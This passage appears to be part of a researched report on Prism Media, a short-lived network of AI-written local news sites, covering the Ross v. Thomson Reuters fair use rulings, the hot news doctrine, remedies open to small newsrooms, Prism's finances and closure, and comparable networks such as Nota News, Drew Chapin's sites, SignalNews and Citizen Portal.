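Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled on 11 February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes To Train AI Legal Search Competitor* reports that Ross's expert had conceded that the questions in the relevant memos were worded much like the headnotes and differently from the court decisions. Bibas rejected the fair use defence, largely because Ross had used the headnotes to develop a competitor to Westlaw.

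The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. The headnotes were original because the editors had chosen which points to summarise and how to express them. Only the second fair use factor, the factual nature of the headnotes, favoured Ross. The court found harm under the fourth factor, both to Westlaw's existing business and to a developing market in licences for AI training, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*.

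Ross defended its use of the headnotes as intermediate copying. The court said such copying is justified only when it is the only way to reach material that copyright does not protect, and Ross could have used the court decisions themselves. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

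Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Schliep, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, 2026). The court refused on 2 December (Moreno, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*, 2026). Ross could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Otherwise it goes back to Delaware for a trial on the remaining issues and damages, although Ross has closed.

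### Does Prism's method fit the Ross case?

The media lawyer David Hoppe thought Koren's account of Prism's method could harm the company more than admitting to copying. He told Spin Class that the account matched "the fact pattern that sank the fair use defense" in *Ross*, because Prism had built a product on other people's content and then competed with them for readers and advertising. Hoppe said this in August, when Bibas's ruling was the only one in the case, and the appeal has since strengthened the precedent.

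The comparison with Ross works well on the question of competition. Prism's position was worse in one respect, because it displayed other outlets' photographs on its pages, while Ross did not display the headnotes.

It works less well for the text. Ross lost on fair use after the judge had compared thousands of headnotes with the memos and found them so similar that no reasonable jury could disagree. A newspaper suing Prism would first have to show that Prism's articles were too similar to its own, and Koren's claim to have taken only facts is a denial of infringement rather than a fair use defense.

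Ross's tool also returned passages from existing decisions, while Prism's system wrote new text. The Third Circuit drew this distinction in a footnote about the US Justice Department's view that training a model to generate original responses is transformative. The footnote may not help a company like Prism much, because it concerns training, and Prism probably gave articles to a model that someone else had trained and had it rewrite them.

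The court's point about necessity could help either Prism or UpNorthLive. Ross could have used the court decisions for free. Prism had no other written source for what Ezell told a television reporter, so it could argue that it had to copy the report to get the facts. UpNorthLive could reply that Prism only had to call Ezell. I think UpNorthLive has the stronger argument, though a court might hesitate to require original interviews from everyone who repeats a fact in the news.

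A Michigan court would not have to follow *Ross*, because Michigan is in the Sixth Circuit, not the Third, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

### Rulings on AI and news in 2026

As of early November, the court had not ruled on fair use in the most important American case on AI and news, which the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that they object both to training models on their articles and to retrieving articles to answer a user's question. The ruling on retrieval would matter more than the one on training to a network like Prism's, because its system had to look up new stories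 every day.

On 30 September, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed Penske Media's lawsuit over Google's AI summaries, which was brought under antitrust law rather than copyright law. Penske, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, argued that Google in effect made publishers supply content for the summaries in exchange for search traffic. Mehta dismissed the suit because the two sides had never made such a bargain, writing that "an expectation is not an agreement", as Bryant reported in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (2026). He expressed some sympathy for publishers whose content Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*. An antitrust claim would be even weaker against a four-person company with no power over anyone's traffic.

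The Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using the news agency ANI's work while their case continues. The judge found that facts in news articles are generally free to use and that the two companies work in different sectors, so ANI had shown no economic harm, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*. The judge left the question of retrieved articles for the main proceedings. Prism could not have argued that it worked in a different sector, because it also published local news.

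### The "hot news" claim

One old legal claim does protect facts, at least for a few hours. During the First World War, Britain and France barred the International News Service (INS) from their telegraph lines. INS took war news from the Associated Press's bulletin boards and from early editions of East Coast newspapers, rewrote some of it and sent it to its own clients. Those clients could sometimes print the news before the AP's customers further west. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled that this was unfair competition. The Court said the public could repeat the news, but a competitor could not "reap where it has not sown" by selling it while it was still fresh.

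This describes Prism rather well, but the claim is now very limited. In 1938 the Supreme Court abolished the general federal common law on which the decision rested, so a hot news claim now depends on state law. In 1976 Congress made federal copyright law override state claims that protect much the same rights.

In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the New York appeals court left a narrow exception. The basketball league had sued over a pager that showed live scores, and lost. The court said that to win, a plaintiff must have spent money gathering time-sensitive information, and a direct competitor must be free-riding on that effort. The free-riding must also threaten to reduce the incentive to gather the information so much that the product might disappear or become much worse.

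The same court narrowed the exception again in *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall* (2011). A website published investment banks' stock recommendations before the banks wanted them public. The court held that the site was not free-riding, because it reported that a bank had made a recommendation and named the bank. More recently, Judge Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' unfair competition claim against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss* (2025).

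IPR or the Record-Eagle could meet part of the *Motorola* test, because they pay reporters to gather news and Prism competed with them directly. Prism also credited the articles to invented reporters, which makes it look more like INS than like the stock website. But a profile of a chicken farmer and a latency test are not time-sensitive. A publisher would also find it very hard to show that a site with few readers threatened a newsroom's survival. Michigan's courts might not accept the claim at all.

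### What a small newsroom could do

Writing to the publisher is the cheapest step, and IPR got corrections from Prism that way. If that fails, a newsroom can send a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to the site's host, to Facebook or to Google. The notice identifies the original and the copy and states that the owner has not permitted the use. The newsroom doesn't need a lawyer or a registered copyright to send one. Recipients usually remove the material because doing so promptly protects them from liability. It doesn't matter where the publisher is based if the host is American.

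A publisher can object with a counter-notice, and the host then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the newsroom sues. But a foreign publisher that files one must accept the jurisdiction of an American court, which a small start-up might prefer to avoid. Hosts must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, so Prism might have risked losing its Facebook pages after several valid notices about its photographs.

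Notices are much less useful against rewritten text. A newsroom can't honestly claim infringement when a site has taken only facts, and a newsroom that knowingly makes a false claim may owe damages. Notices also take up staff time. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Spin Class that a multinational company could afford this kind of fight more easily than a struggling local newsroom.

An American publisher must register its work before suing for infringement. If it registers before the copying starts, or within three months of publication, it can also ask for its lawyers' fees and for statutory damages, which are usually between $750 and $30,000 per work and don't require proof of a loss. Without timely registration, it can recover only its actual loss and the infringer's profits from the copying, which for one picture of a chicken farm might be no more than an ordinary licence fee.

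Since 2024 the US Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates with one application. At the original fee of $95, a year of monthly applications would cost $1,140. Most newsrooms could afford that, but the application covers only material the publisher fully owns, which can exclude freelancers' photographs. Leibowitz has a small advantage because foreign works generally don't need registration before a lawsuit, but he would still need to register to get statutory damages.

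A newsroom can also use a robots.txt file on its website to tell AI companies' programs to stay away. In December 2025 Judge Stein ruled that these instructions are only requests, so ignoring them does not break the federal law against bypassing access controls, according to Mondaq's *In Re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. But in the Cohere case, the publishers cited such instructions and a cease-and-desist letter as evidence that the company knew it had no permission, and McMahon accepted this as part of a plausible claim.

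If Prism's system removed a photographer's credit, the copyright owner might have a separate claim with damages of at least $2,500 per violation. Most courts don't require registration for this claim. But the owner would have to prove that Prism removed the credit knowingly, which is difficult when software chose the picture and wrote the caption.

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office, charges $100 to file a case, allows people to appear without a lawyer and can award up to $30,000, which seems to suit a dispute over one photograph. It cannot hear a claim against a person or company based outside the United States unless that party started the case. Prism had its head office in Tel Aviv, so a Michigan newsroom could have used the board only if there was an American company to name. Even then, Prism could have opted out within 60 days.

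The newsroom's remaining option is to sue in federal court. A Michigan judge would probably accept jurisdiction over a company that ran a site for Grand Traverse County, but the newsroom would have to serve the company in Israel and perhaps ask an Israeli court to enforce the judgment. Even a small copyright case can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars if it goes to trial. Several outlets could split the cost, but a company that had shut down its only product might have little money to pay them.

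The time limit for a copyright claim is three years, so outlets whose photographs Prism used in the summer of 2026 generally have until the summer of 2029 to sue. They would need copies of the pages, which are no longer online.

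## The company's business, audience and closure

Prism Media did not name its owners in the launch announcement. It gave one contact, "Nadav", at a general email address. Media Bias Fact Check reviewed the network's website in July and found that the "About" page did not clearly identify any owners, editors or investors. Most of what is known about them comes from LinkedIn profiles and the Israeli business press.

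### The founders

Dekel Valtzer, the chief executive and a co-founder, is a former professional tennis player who had worked at the accounting firm KPMG and the software company Monday.com. Nadav Klinger, also a co-founder, had been a software engineer at several small Israeli companies, including two dating apps that have since closed. Interlochen Public Radio (IPR) called Daniel Koren a third founder, while Spin Class called him head of growth partnerships. Spin Class is probably right, because it had the longer correspondence with him. As far as Spin Class could tell, none of the four employees had ever worked in media.

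Valtzer's previous company, Avo, began delivering groceries in 2018 to workers in large office buildings, because taking many orders to one address made each delivery cheaper. During the pandemic it expanded to apartment buildings and university campuses, and its New York operations lost money. Valtzer then tried to raise $70 million to $100 million, could not get acceptable terms, and laid off 500 of Avo's 750 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli grocery delivery startup Avo lays off 500* (2022). A month later Avo closed in Israel and cut back its remaining U.S. operations. It had raised more than $90 million, Globes' *Deliveries startup Avo shuts down Israel operations* reported.

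Avo's failure, which Spin Class treated as a reason to doubt Prism, is weak evidence, since most start-ups fail and many good founders have a failure behind them. But the two businesses are similar in that both depended on serving each customer very cheaply in an industry with thin margins. Valtzer told Globes in 2022 that Avo's model could be profitable and "it just takes time to get there".

### The investor

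Spin Class, citing the business database Crunchbase, reported that Prism's lead investor was Flex Capital, an American venture capital fund. In its newsletter for the last quarter of 2025, Flex Capital (2026) listed Prism Media among nine new investments and described it as "Local media reimagined for the AI era".

Neither company has said how much Flex invested in Prism. Flex's early stakes are usually between $500,000 and $2 million, or at most 1% of its $200 million fund, and it made 68 investments in 2025. Funds like this expect most of their companies to fail and a few to earn back the losses, so the investment does not show that anyone at Flex thought Prism was likely to succeed.

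Auren Hoffman, a partner at Flex, told Emily Horne of Spin Class that he had not heard of Prism. When Horne sent him a picture of Prism's entry on Flex's website, he replied that he was on holiday and could look at the questions later that week, but he never answered them.

Horne thought Prism was an odd choice for a fund with no other investments in journalism. But the newsletter lists Prism alongside Nell Technologies, described as "AI that enables you to create media on any topic", so Flex may have seen Prism primarily as an AI company.

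### Counties, hobbies and employers

Of Prism's at least 200 sites, 84 covered counties and around 20 covered large employers. That leaves roughly 100 for hobbies and other interests, such as sourdough baking, drone racing, mechanical keyboards and miniature painting.

The employer sites included ones for Starbucks, McDonald's and Goldman Sachs. Prism called each "a tailored magazine" for the company's employees and alumni, which could easily suggest that the employer was involved. The launch announcement repeatedly used the KPMG site as an example, but a KPMG spokesperson told Spin Class that KPMG's American firm had "no commercial relationship" with Prism and had not known about the site.

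Koren said users had created some of the publications. A former Monday.com employee, for instance, could start one for other former employees. Valtzer used to work at both Monday.com and KPMG, so someone at Prism may have chosen at least those two subjects. Koren would not say whether any of the other employers had an agreement with Prism.

These sites also fit Prism's stated purpose poorly. The announcement said that a workplace publication for a mid-size company had no obvious way to make money, but Starbucks and McDonald's are very large companies that business reporters cover regularly.

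### The argument for very small audiences

Prism argued that AI could make rural counties cheap enough to cover, and its launch announcement extended the argument to hobbies and workplaces. Bonsai growers, for example, live in many different states, which makes them useless to a local advertiser. "The audiences existed; the economics did not," the announcement said. It argued that with AI, one company could serve hundreds of such groups at once.

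This is a good argument about costs, but it leaves out income. Cheaper articles do not make a bonsai grower worth more to an advertiser. IPR wrote that Prism's launch material described a plan to earn advertising revenue at scale. Media Bias Fact Check reviewed the site two months after launch and found no clear way for it to make money. Prism may have sold very little advertising by then.

Automated advertising lets a publisher sell ads without employing a salesperson or finding a local shop that wants to advertise. When someone opens a page, software auctions the space on it to advertisers anywhere in the country, who may be more interested in the reader's browsing history than in the page. The price is low because the page competes with millions of others.

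Low costs help competitors too. Asked how long it would take him to build a network of Prism's size, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute said "maybe a day?", presumably not counting the time needed to find readers. If he is even roughly right, several such sites would soon compete for any small audience that proved profitable.

### How many page views would pay four people?

Advertisers in these auctions pay for each impression, meaning each time an ad is shown. DataBeat, which tracks automated advertising sales, recorded more than $55 million in monthly revenue from more than 35 billion impressions, according to PPC Land (2026). That is about $1.57 per thousand impressions.

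The other figures in this example are assumptions, because Prism published no accounts. If each of the four employees cost $100,000 a year, Prism would have needed $400,000 a year to cover them. If each page showed three advertisements, it would have earned $4.71 per thousand page views. It would therefore have needed about 85 million page views a year, or about 1,160 a day on each site if there were exactly 200 sites with equal traffic.

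| Advertisements per page (assumed) | Income per 1,000 page views | Page views needed per site per month | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.57 | 106,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | $4.71 | 35,400 | 1,160 |
| 5 | $7.86 | 21,200 | 700 |

With three advertisements and four stories a day, the middle of the Grand Traverse site's range, each story would need about 290 views. In the announcement's rural county of 30,000 people, residents would have to open an average of about 14 pages each per year. A popular local website could manage that, but Prism's 200 sites, which included one about mechanical keyboards, needed to average this result.

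The real target was probably higher. DataBeat's average includes video ads, which tend to cost more than ads on a page of text, and an unknown website is unlikely to earn the average rate. The example also leaves out the cost of the AI system. If an article and its illustration cost 10 cents to produce, publishing four a day on each of 200 sites would add about $29,000 a year. That is small compared with the salaries, which supports Prism's claim that AI had made the writing itself very cheap.

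Rising advertising prices in 2026 would have helped the company. In a later report, PPC Land (2026) put the price of display advertisements, which appear beside text, 26.9% higher than a year earlier. Another rise of that size would reduce the page views needed by about a fifth.

A company can also charge the people who run its sites. Daily News, a newer AI local news business, charges its editors at least $299 a month and takes half of any further subscription revenue, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* (2026). At the minimum fee, 112 editors would bring in the same $400,000 a year, regardless of how many people read their sites.

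### How many readers Prism had

Prism said in the announcement of 26 May that it had already drawn "hundreds of thousands of visitors and millions of social impressions". A social impression only means that a post appeared on someone's screen. Later that summer, Koren told Spin Class that "the vast majority" of the sites got very little traffic. Koren wrote that many had virtually no readers because Google had not yet indexed them, which means their pages could not appear in its search results.

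Both statements can be true. Even a million visitors would average only 5,000 per site over the months since the first sites opened, and a few popular sites could have had most of them. The announcement did not say what period the total covered or whether it excluded automated visits. Prism had reason to present its audience as large when it was launching a product and as small when a journalist was asking about the harm it had done.

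Prism would have earned very little even if the larger claim were true. If 900,000 visitors had each opened two pages with three advertisements, it would have earned about $8,500, enough to pay the four employees in the example for about eight days.

There seems to be no independent count of Prism's visitors. Media Bias Fact Check rated the traffic "minimal" in late July, which agrees with Koren, but that rating is only a broad category. The McKinley County site's thousands of Facebook followers may have seen many Prism headlines, but Prism would have earned advertising money on its own site only when someone clicked through.

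Koren blamed the lack of readers on Prism's youth as a company, but more time might not have helped. Google's spam policies cover mass-produced pages that add little value for readers, so Google might never have indexed some of the sites.

### Did Prism take money from local newsrooms?

Mahadevan told IPR that sites like Prism's "siphon away clicks, they siphon away ad dollars" from newsrooms that pay people to attend meetings and call sources. Someone who reads a rewritten UpNorthLive story on another site may not open the original, in which case UpNorthLive earns nothing from that reader.

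The amounts were probably tiny in Prism's case. The Grand Traverse site very likely did not reach the 1,160 daily page views in the example. If it had, and if every view would otherwise have gone to a local newsroom, Traverse City's newsrooms would together have lost $2,000 a year at the same advertising rate. Newsrooms that sell advertisements directly to local businesses may earn several times more per page, but even $10,000 would pay only a small part of one reporter's salary.

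Lost subscriptions would matter more. If a dozen people stopped paying $15 a month because they got enough local news for free, a newspaper would lose over $2,000 a year. Nobody has reported that this happened. Traffic figures for Prism's website would not fully reveal it either, because people may feel informed after reading only headlines on Facebook and click through to neither Prism nor the newspaper.

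Mahadevan's other comments weaken the claim as it applies to Prism. He told Spin Class that he saw no compelling product and that it was "insane" to expect a return on money put into it. A site with so little appeal is unlikely to take many readers from the Record-Eagle. He was describing a growing type of website, and he may be right about all such sites together, but Prism is a poor example of the financial harm. The clearer harm to newsrooms was the time reporters spent finding errors and asking for corrections.

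### Questions about data and politics

Horne also asked whether advertising was the real purpose. Flex Capital's partners had built successful data and advertising companies, including LiveRamp. A large network of local sites could collect information on what people in each county read and shared. Horne asked whether this had attracted the investors, and concluded, "I still don't know."

Nothing published so far shows that Prism collected or sold data in this way. The low traffic is another reason for doubt, because a site with almost no readers can collect very little data about them. The idea would have made sense only if the network had grown enormously.

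The political question is more speculative. Hoffman co-founded Dialog, a private gathering, with the investor Peter Thiel, who financed the lawsuit that brought down the news site Gawker. Thiel has also backed State Affairs, a start-up whose human journalists cover state governments. Their stories feed a language model for paying subscribers. Hoffman did not answer when Horne asked whether he and Thiel had discussed their investments in local news. Horne wrote that she had far more questions than answers.

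Media Bias Fact Check found no consistent political slant in Prism's articles, and an investor's acquaintances are not evidence of what the company published. Prism told Spin Class that it had never "been approached by any government or political organization regarding content distribution". This denial does not cover data or requests from investors, but no one has produced evidence of either. Horne is right that a company could change the tone of every site at once by altering its software, which is a reason to want to know who owns such a network even when its stories are about minor local matters.

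### From launch to shutdown

The network closed 79 days after its official launch and four weeks after IPR's first article. On 13 August, as Horne was finishing the second part of her investigation, the sites went down "for maintenance". They were still down more than nine hours later, when she published it.

By 17 August the notice had changed to read "We have currently completed our initial experiment". In it, Prism thanked participants and announced that all activity was "suspended for the foreseeable future". Howard reported that Prism had also removed months of posts from its Facebook pages. The next day IPR released a podcast episode on the closure, *Prism News disappears into thin air* (Howard and Horne, 2026).

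| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The McKinley County site opens | Lohmann |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Flex Capital invests | Flex Capital |
| Spring 2026 | The Grand Traverse site appears | Interlochen Public Radio |
| 26 May | Prism announces more than 200 publications | Prism Media |
| 16 July | IPR reports that the Grand Traverse site has no human reporters | Interlochen Public Radio |
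| 27 July | Officials in Gallup criticise Prism's flood coverage | Lohmann |
| Around early August | The first part of Horne's investigation appears | Spin Class |
| 13 August | The sites go down "for maintenance" | Spin Class |
| By 17 August | The closing message appears and the Facebook pages are empty | Howard |

Prism first used the word "experiment" in its closing message. In May, it had described a publishing platform whose list of titles "keeps growing", and it had promised "a complete reinvention of how humanity stays informed" on its homepage. Prism did not explain in the closing message what the experiment had tested or what the company had learned.

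### Why it closed

Prism gave no reason for the closure, and it had not replied to IPR's request for comment when Howard's article came out. Press criticism, money and legal risk are possible causes.

The timing makes press criticism a likely cause of the closure. Other AI news sites disappeared in 2026 after reporters contacted the people behind them, including one described in WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026) and 21 in Straight Arrow's *Cluster of AI news sites suddenly go dark*. But Prism stayed online for four weeks after IPR's article, corrected several stories and sent Spin Class a fairly detailed defence. If criticism did end the project, it probably did so by building up over time or by affecting someone Prism depended on.

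Financial reasons are at least as plausible an explanation for the closure. In the example above, a stake of $500,000 would pay four people for 15 months, and Flex had invested less than 11 months before the closure. Prism therefore may not have run out of money, although its real costs and funding are unknown. Founders often close a company before its money runs out if the numbers look hopeless, and Koren's description of sites with virtually no readers suggests that Prism's did. A company that had planned only a short test might also have stopped then, but it would have been odd for it to announce a national launch less than three months before closing.

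Legal risk may have contributed to the closure. Prism had published a minor's name and other outlets' photographs, and by August Horne was asking its investor about the risk of lawsuits. The lawyer David Hoppe told her that courts are reluctant to hold a fund responsible "just because a fund wrote a check". Hoppe thought this could change if the fund had a seat on the company's board and kept financing it after learning of the problem. It isn't known whether Flex had a seat. None of the reports on the closure mentions a lawsuit, and closing the sites would not protect Prism from claims over articles it had already published.

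There were no reports by early December 2026 that Prism had returned. The closing message described the activity as suspended, which left open a return. The company could presumably restart its software at little cost, but it would still need to find readers.

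## Other AI-written local news sites compared with Prism

At least three other networks of websites published AI rewrites of American local news in 2026. Two of them, Nota News and a group of sites run by a reputation consultant named Drew Chapin, went offline before Prism did. The third, SignalNews, was still growing in November. Citizen Portal and the Cleveland Plain Dealer also use AI to write local news, but Citizen Portal works from recordings of public meetings and the Plain Dealer from its own reporters' notes, rather than from rival outlets' reporting.

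### Nota News

Nota sells AI tools to newsrooms, including The Boston Globe. In September 2025 it launched 11 news sites of its own, in English and Spanish, nearly all of which covered a single county. Their articles were supposed to come from public material such as press releases and videos of council meetings. Poynter (2026) found more than 70 stories that used the work of at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit, and more than 30 copied images.

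Unlike Prism, Nota had a person produce each article. By the end, two part-time editors ran all 11 sites. One of them, Jorge Rodríguez, lived in Guatemala and oversaw the sites for Henrico and Chesterfield counties in Virginia, among others. Rodríguez told Poynter that he often searched Google for the county and used whatever came up, including local news articles. He ran the text through Nota's tools, looked over the result and published it under his own name. Google Translate produced the Spanish version.

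Rodríguez apologised to the journalists, but said that nobody had told him not to use news articles and that no editor checked his work. When he asked at an early meeting whether he could use photos he had found, the answer was "Don't worry about that now." Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, blamed a "failure of contractor journalists to follow our editorial standards". That can't be the whole explanation, because Rodríguez said Nota had no written rules, and 41 of the copied stories carried the byline of the network's editorial director, who declined to comment.

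Nota's targets also encouraged copying. According to Rodríguez, the goal was 10 to 15 stories a day. Dulce Ramos, who worked on the sites until December, used only official websites, public images and recordings of county board meetings, and averaged 10 to 15 stories a week. That would be about a fifth of the goal if it applied to each editor, which is unclear.

Brandau had told The Wall Street Journal that a Nota story cost less than $10 to produce. Rodríguez was earning $30 an hour by the end, so $10 would have paid for 20 minutes of his time, enough to rewrite someone else's article but not to watch a three-hour council meeting and check a summary against it. Tom Lappas, who publishes the Henrico Citizen, said a properly reported article can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. For one of the articles Nota took from his paper, about a Mexican bakery, the reporter had visited the shop,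 interviewed the staff in Spanish, tasted the cake and taken photographs.

The editors also missed errors. On 3 March 2026 a Nota site reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. The bill had passed two years earlier, and the site's source was a television station's story from February 2024. Prism made much the same mistake in Gallup with the robbery from 2020, but no one had read that article before publication. Other Nota stories put quotation marks around paraphrases, and one called the painter Georgia O'Keeffe "Ga. O'Keeffe".

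In at least one case, Nota's close copying protected the people in a story. The Kansas City Star had explained why it was not naming four high school students who faced criminal charges. Nota's version also left out the names and repeated that "The Star" was not naming them, though it did not mention the Star anywhere else. Prism's system, by contrast, named a teenager whose identity IPR had protected, possibly because it drew on material beyond the original story.

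Axios Richmond contacted Nota on Friday 27 March about Lappas's complaint that Nota's Henrico site had stolen his paper's work. All 11 sites were offline by the following Tuesday, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*. Brandau had earlier told Axios that Nota's editorial staff wrote and fact-checked every story. In an interview with Poynter that Tuesday, he first called the closure a pause, then said half an hour later that it was probably permanent.

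Brandau also called the sites "live experiments" that Nota never meant the public to see. But Nota had listed all 11 addresses in a press release, and on one site it asked readers for $5 a month, which Brandau said was a test that brought in no money. He may well be right that each story got only a handful of views, mostly from Nota's own engineers, in which case the copied outlets lost almost no readers. But some of those outlets were Nota's customers, including Community Journals, a South Carolina publisher that was paying $99 a month for Nota's tools when Nota copied two of its articles.

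Like Prism, Nota presented its sites as a remedy for news deserts, but Axios found that several of the counties were not on Medill's list. Johnson County, Kansas, already had local outlets.

### The South Florida Standard

The South Florida Standard published three stories a day, including weekends, under the names of invented reporters. Its supposed editor-in-chief, "Sofia Delgado", was a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. Much of its content appears to have come from Florida Politics, a real website about the state's government, according to The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026).

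One of the invented reporters shared a name with a real journalist, Blake Morrison, which helped expose the site. The Trib told Morrison, who told his friend Brian Reed, host of the podcast "Question Everything". Zach St. Louis, a producer on the podcast, then helped find markers in the site's code that connected it to more than a dozen similar sites, as The Florida Trib (2026) explained in a later article.

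Casey Frechette, a journalism professor at the University of South Florida, also examined the code. He was "99% confident" that one operator controlled the Standard, the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download. The code contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps people push unwelcome results down Google's rankings. Its founder is Drew Chapin, a former start-up chief executive who pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021. Chapin acknowledged that the site was his.

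The site's administrators first told the Trib, in an unsigned email, that they wanted to build up its standing with search engines and then sell it. But Chapin later called it a six-month "experiment" to see whether a site could become an authority on a place, and to learn why his clients' unwanted search results lasted so long. Archived pages show that at least one of the sites dates to 2023.

The reporters' names suggest the sites had another purpose. At least nine names across the three sites matched those of people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. At times in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage shared a name with someone convicted of fraud, and one of the names was Chapin's. The administrators said AI had generated the names at random and any matches were coincidences, which is very hard to believe of that homepage.

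A profile as a journalist could help someone with a conviction by appearing above the old court case in searches for their name. Chapin had recommended this general approach, though not fake journalists, in a webinar for people with white-collar convictions: "Bury it. Take control of the narrative." He would not confirm or deny that any of the names belonged to clients. If they did, the sites existed to support the invented reporters, and the stolen news was there to make those reporters look real. Prism, by contrast, used its personas to make automated news look like a newspaper's.

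Chapin's personas were also harder to expose. The Charleston Sentinel (2026) promised on its "About" page to verify information and seek comment from all sides. According to the page, the site's interim editor had spent a decade at the San Francisco Download. A reader who searched for other evidence of this editor could have found it on another of Chapin's sites. Some of the reporter personas also had personal websites.

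Chapin said he had set up 17 sites in all, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, or roughly 13 visitors per page. He concluded that the experiment had not worked very well, because search engines could distinguish a fake outlet from The New York Times. It had cost him very little, though. He showed a reporter that an AI assistant could build a local news site, with staff and articles, in 15 minutes on a $10 domain name. At that speed, one person would need about 50 hours to set up as many sites as Prism had.

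Even with few readers, such sites can harm the outlets they copy. Peter Schorsch, who publishes Florida Politics, said AI bots sometimes collect so much of his content at once that his own readers can't open the site. He was describing bots in general, but a network that scrapes other outlets' stories to rewrite them adds to the load.

When the Trib began asking questions, the administrators removed the reporters' biographies and then took the Standard offline. Chapin's other news sites have also gone offline. By October, the Standard's web address led to the Trib's investigation.

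### SignalNews

SignalNews publishes AI summaries of local news stories under the byline "SignalNewsAI", each with a link to the original story. Hagi, a reporter at the Virginia public radio station WMRA, found its Harrisonburg site while researching a story. The network had about 25 sites when she started looking into it and 182 by 18 November 2026. The copyright notice on each site names XPR Media, a Florida company that supplies publishers with content from public relations and marketing agencies.

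Hagi named five cities with a SignalNews site, all in Virginia. If the 182 sites were distributed in proportion to population, Michigan would have five or six. Michigan therefore probably has some, but nobody has reported one.

SignalNews is clearly more honest than Prism was about who writes its articles, and readers can reach the original with one click. But its summaries can be very poor. The Daily News-Record, Harrisonburg's newspaper, reported that the town council of nearby Bridgewater had voted to buy four police vehicles. SignalNews' summary first said that an unnamed municipality "in Harrisonburg" was preparing to acquire police vehicles, then called Bridgewater "an entity involved in local services". The system may have had instructions to present every story as Harrisonburg news. The summary also included a low-resolution copy of the newspaper's photograph.

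Readers had no obvious way to report such errors. The contact page still had a blank template field where the corrections address should have been. The newspaper's managing editor, Derek Armstrong, said nobody from SignalNews had been in touch.

Anna Hrábková, XPR's marketing manager, told Hagi that the links were meant to help people discover local journalists. The company also wants schools, sports teams and universities to contribute material. SignalNews has no advertisements or paywall, and Hrábková said the company was still working out how to make money from it. XPR could use the sites to publish its clients' promotional material, which would fit its main business, but she mentioned no such plan.

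### Citizen Portal and meeting recordings

Paul Allen, a co-founder of the genealogy company Ancestry.com, started Citizen Portal in 2023. It collects government documents and transcripts of public meetings from across the country, and its AI writes short articles about the parts it identifies as newsworthy. Because Citizen Portal doesn't depend on other outlets' reporting, it can cover meetings that no journalist attended.

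Citizen Portal covers Detroit, among many other places. In *Here's how Michigan newsrooms are using AI*, Detroit journalist Robinson (2025) describes searching Google for a woman who often criticises the mayor's allies at city council meetings. The first result was a Citizen Portal article about the meeting of 21 January 2025, which, according to the headline, had "erupted" over disrespectful comments about her. Robinson called the incident a trivial debate between members of the public that turned into an argument between two council members over what people may say during public comment.

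Robinson did not report any factual errors in the article. Its weakness was news judgement, since a transcript records what people said but not whether it mattered. A reporter who knew the council would probably have given the argument one sentence or left it out. Instead, the article became the first thing Google showed Robinson about a private citizen. Prism's and Chapin's sites struggled to appear in search results at all, but few pages compete in a search for an unusual name.

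In October 2026 Allen launched Daily News, the franchise whose editors pay to run AI-written papers based mainly on Citizen Portal's data. By early December it had 45 publications, 34 of them with a human editor. The other 11 carried the label "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Articles are credited to a desk, such as the business desk, instead of an invented reporter.

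Editors can leave as many decisions to the AI as they like, so a paper with an editor may still publish articles that no one has checked. Editors don't need experience in journalism. One of them, a part-time lawyer in San Jose, spends four to six hours a day running the papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. The company's software scores each article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, but only after publication.

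Daily News can compete with local newspapers without copying them. In *AI ‘newsroom’ coming to your town in Colorado?*, Hutchins (2026) found it recruiting in Aurora and Ouray, which both have newspapers. Allen has offered not to compete with papers that pay to use his tools, but Erin McIntyre, a co-owner of the Ouray County Plaindealer, saw no way for a legitimate news outlet to work with such sites.

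Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, thought a clearly labelled digest of meetings could be useful in a place with very little coverage. But he worried that people might then think their town had enough news and be less willing to pay for the reporting it still lacked. The same objection applies to Prism's county sites, but it is stronger against a good digest than a bad one, because a good digest is more likely to satisfy readers.

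### The Cleveland rewrite desk

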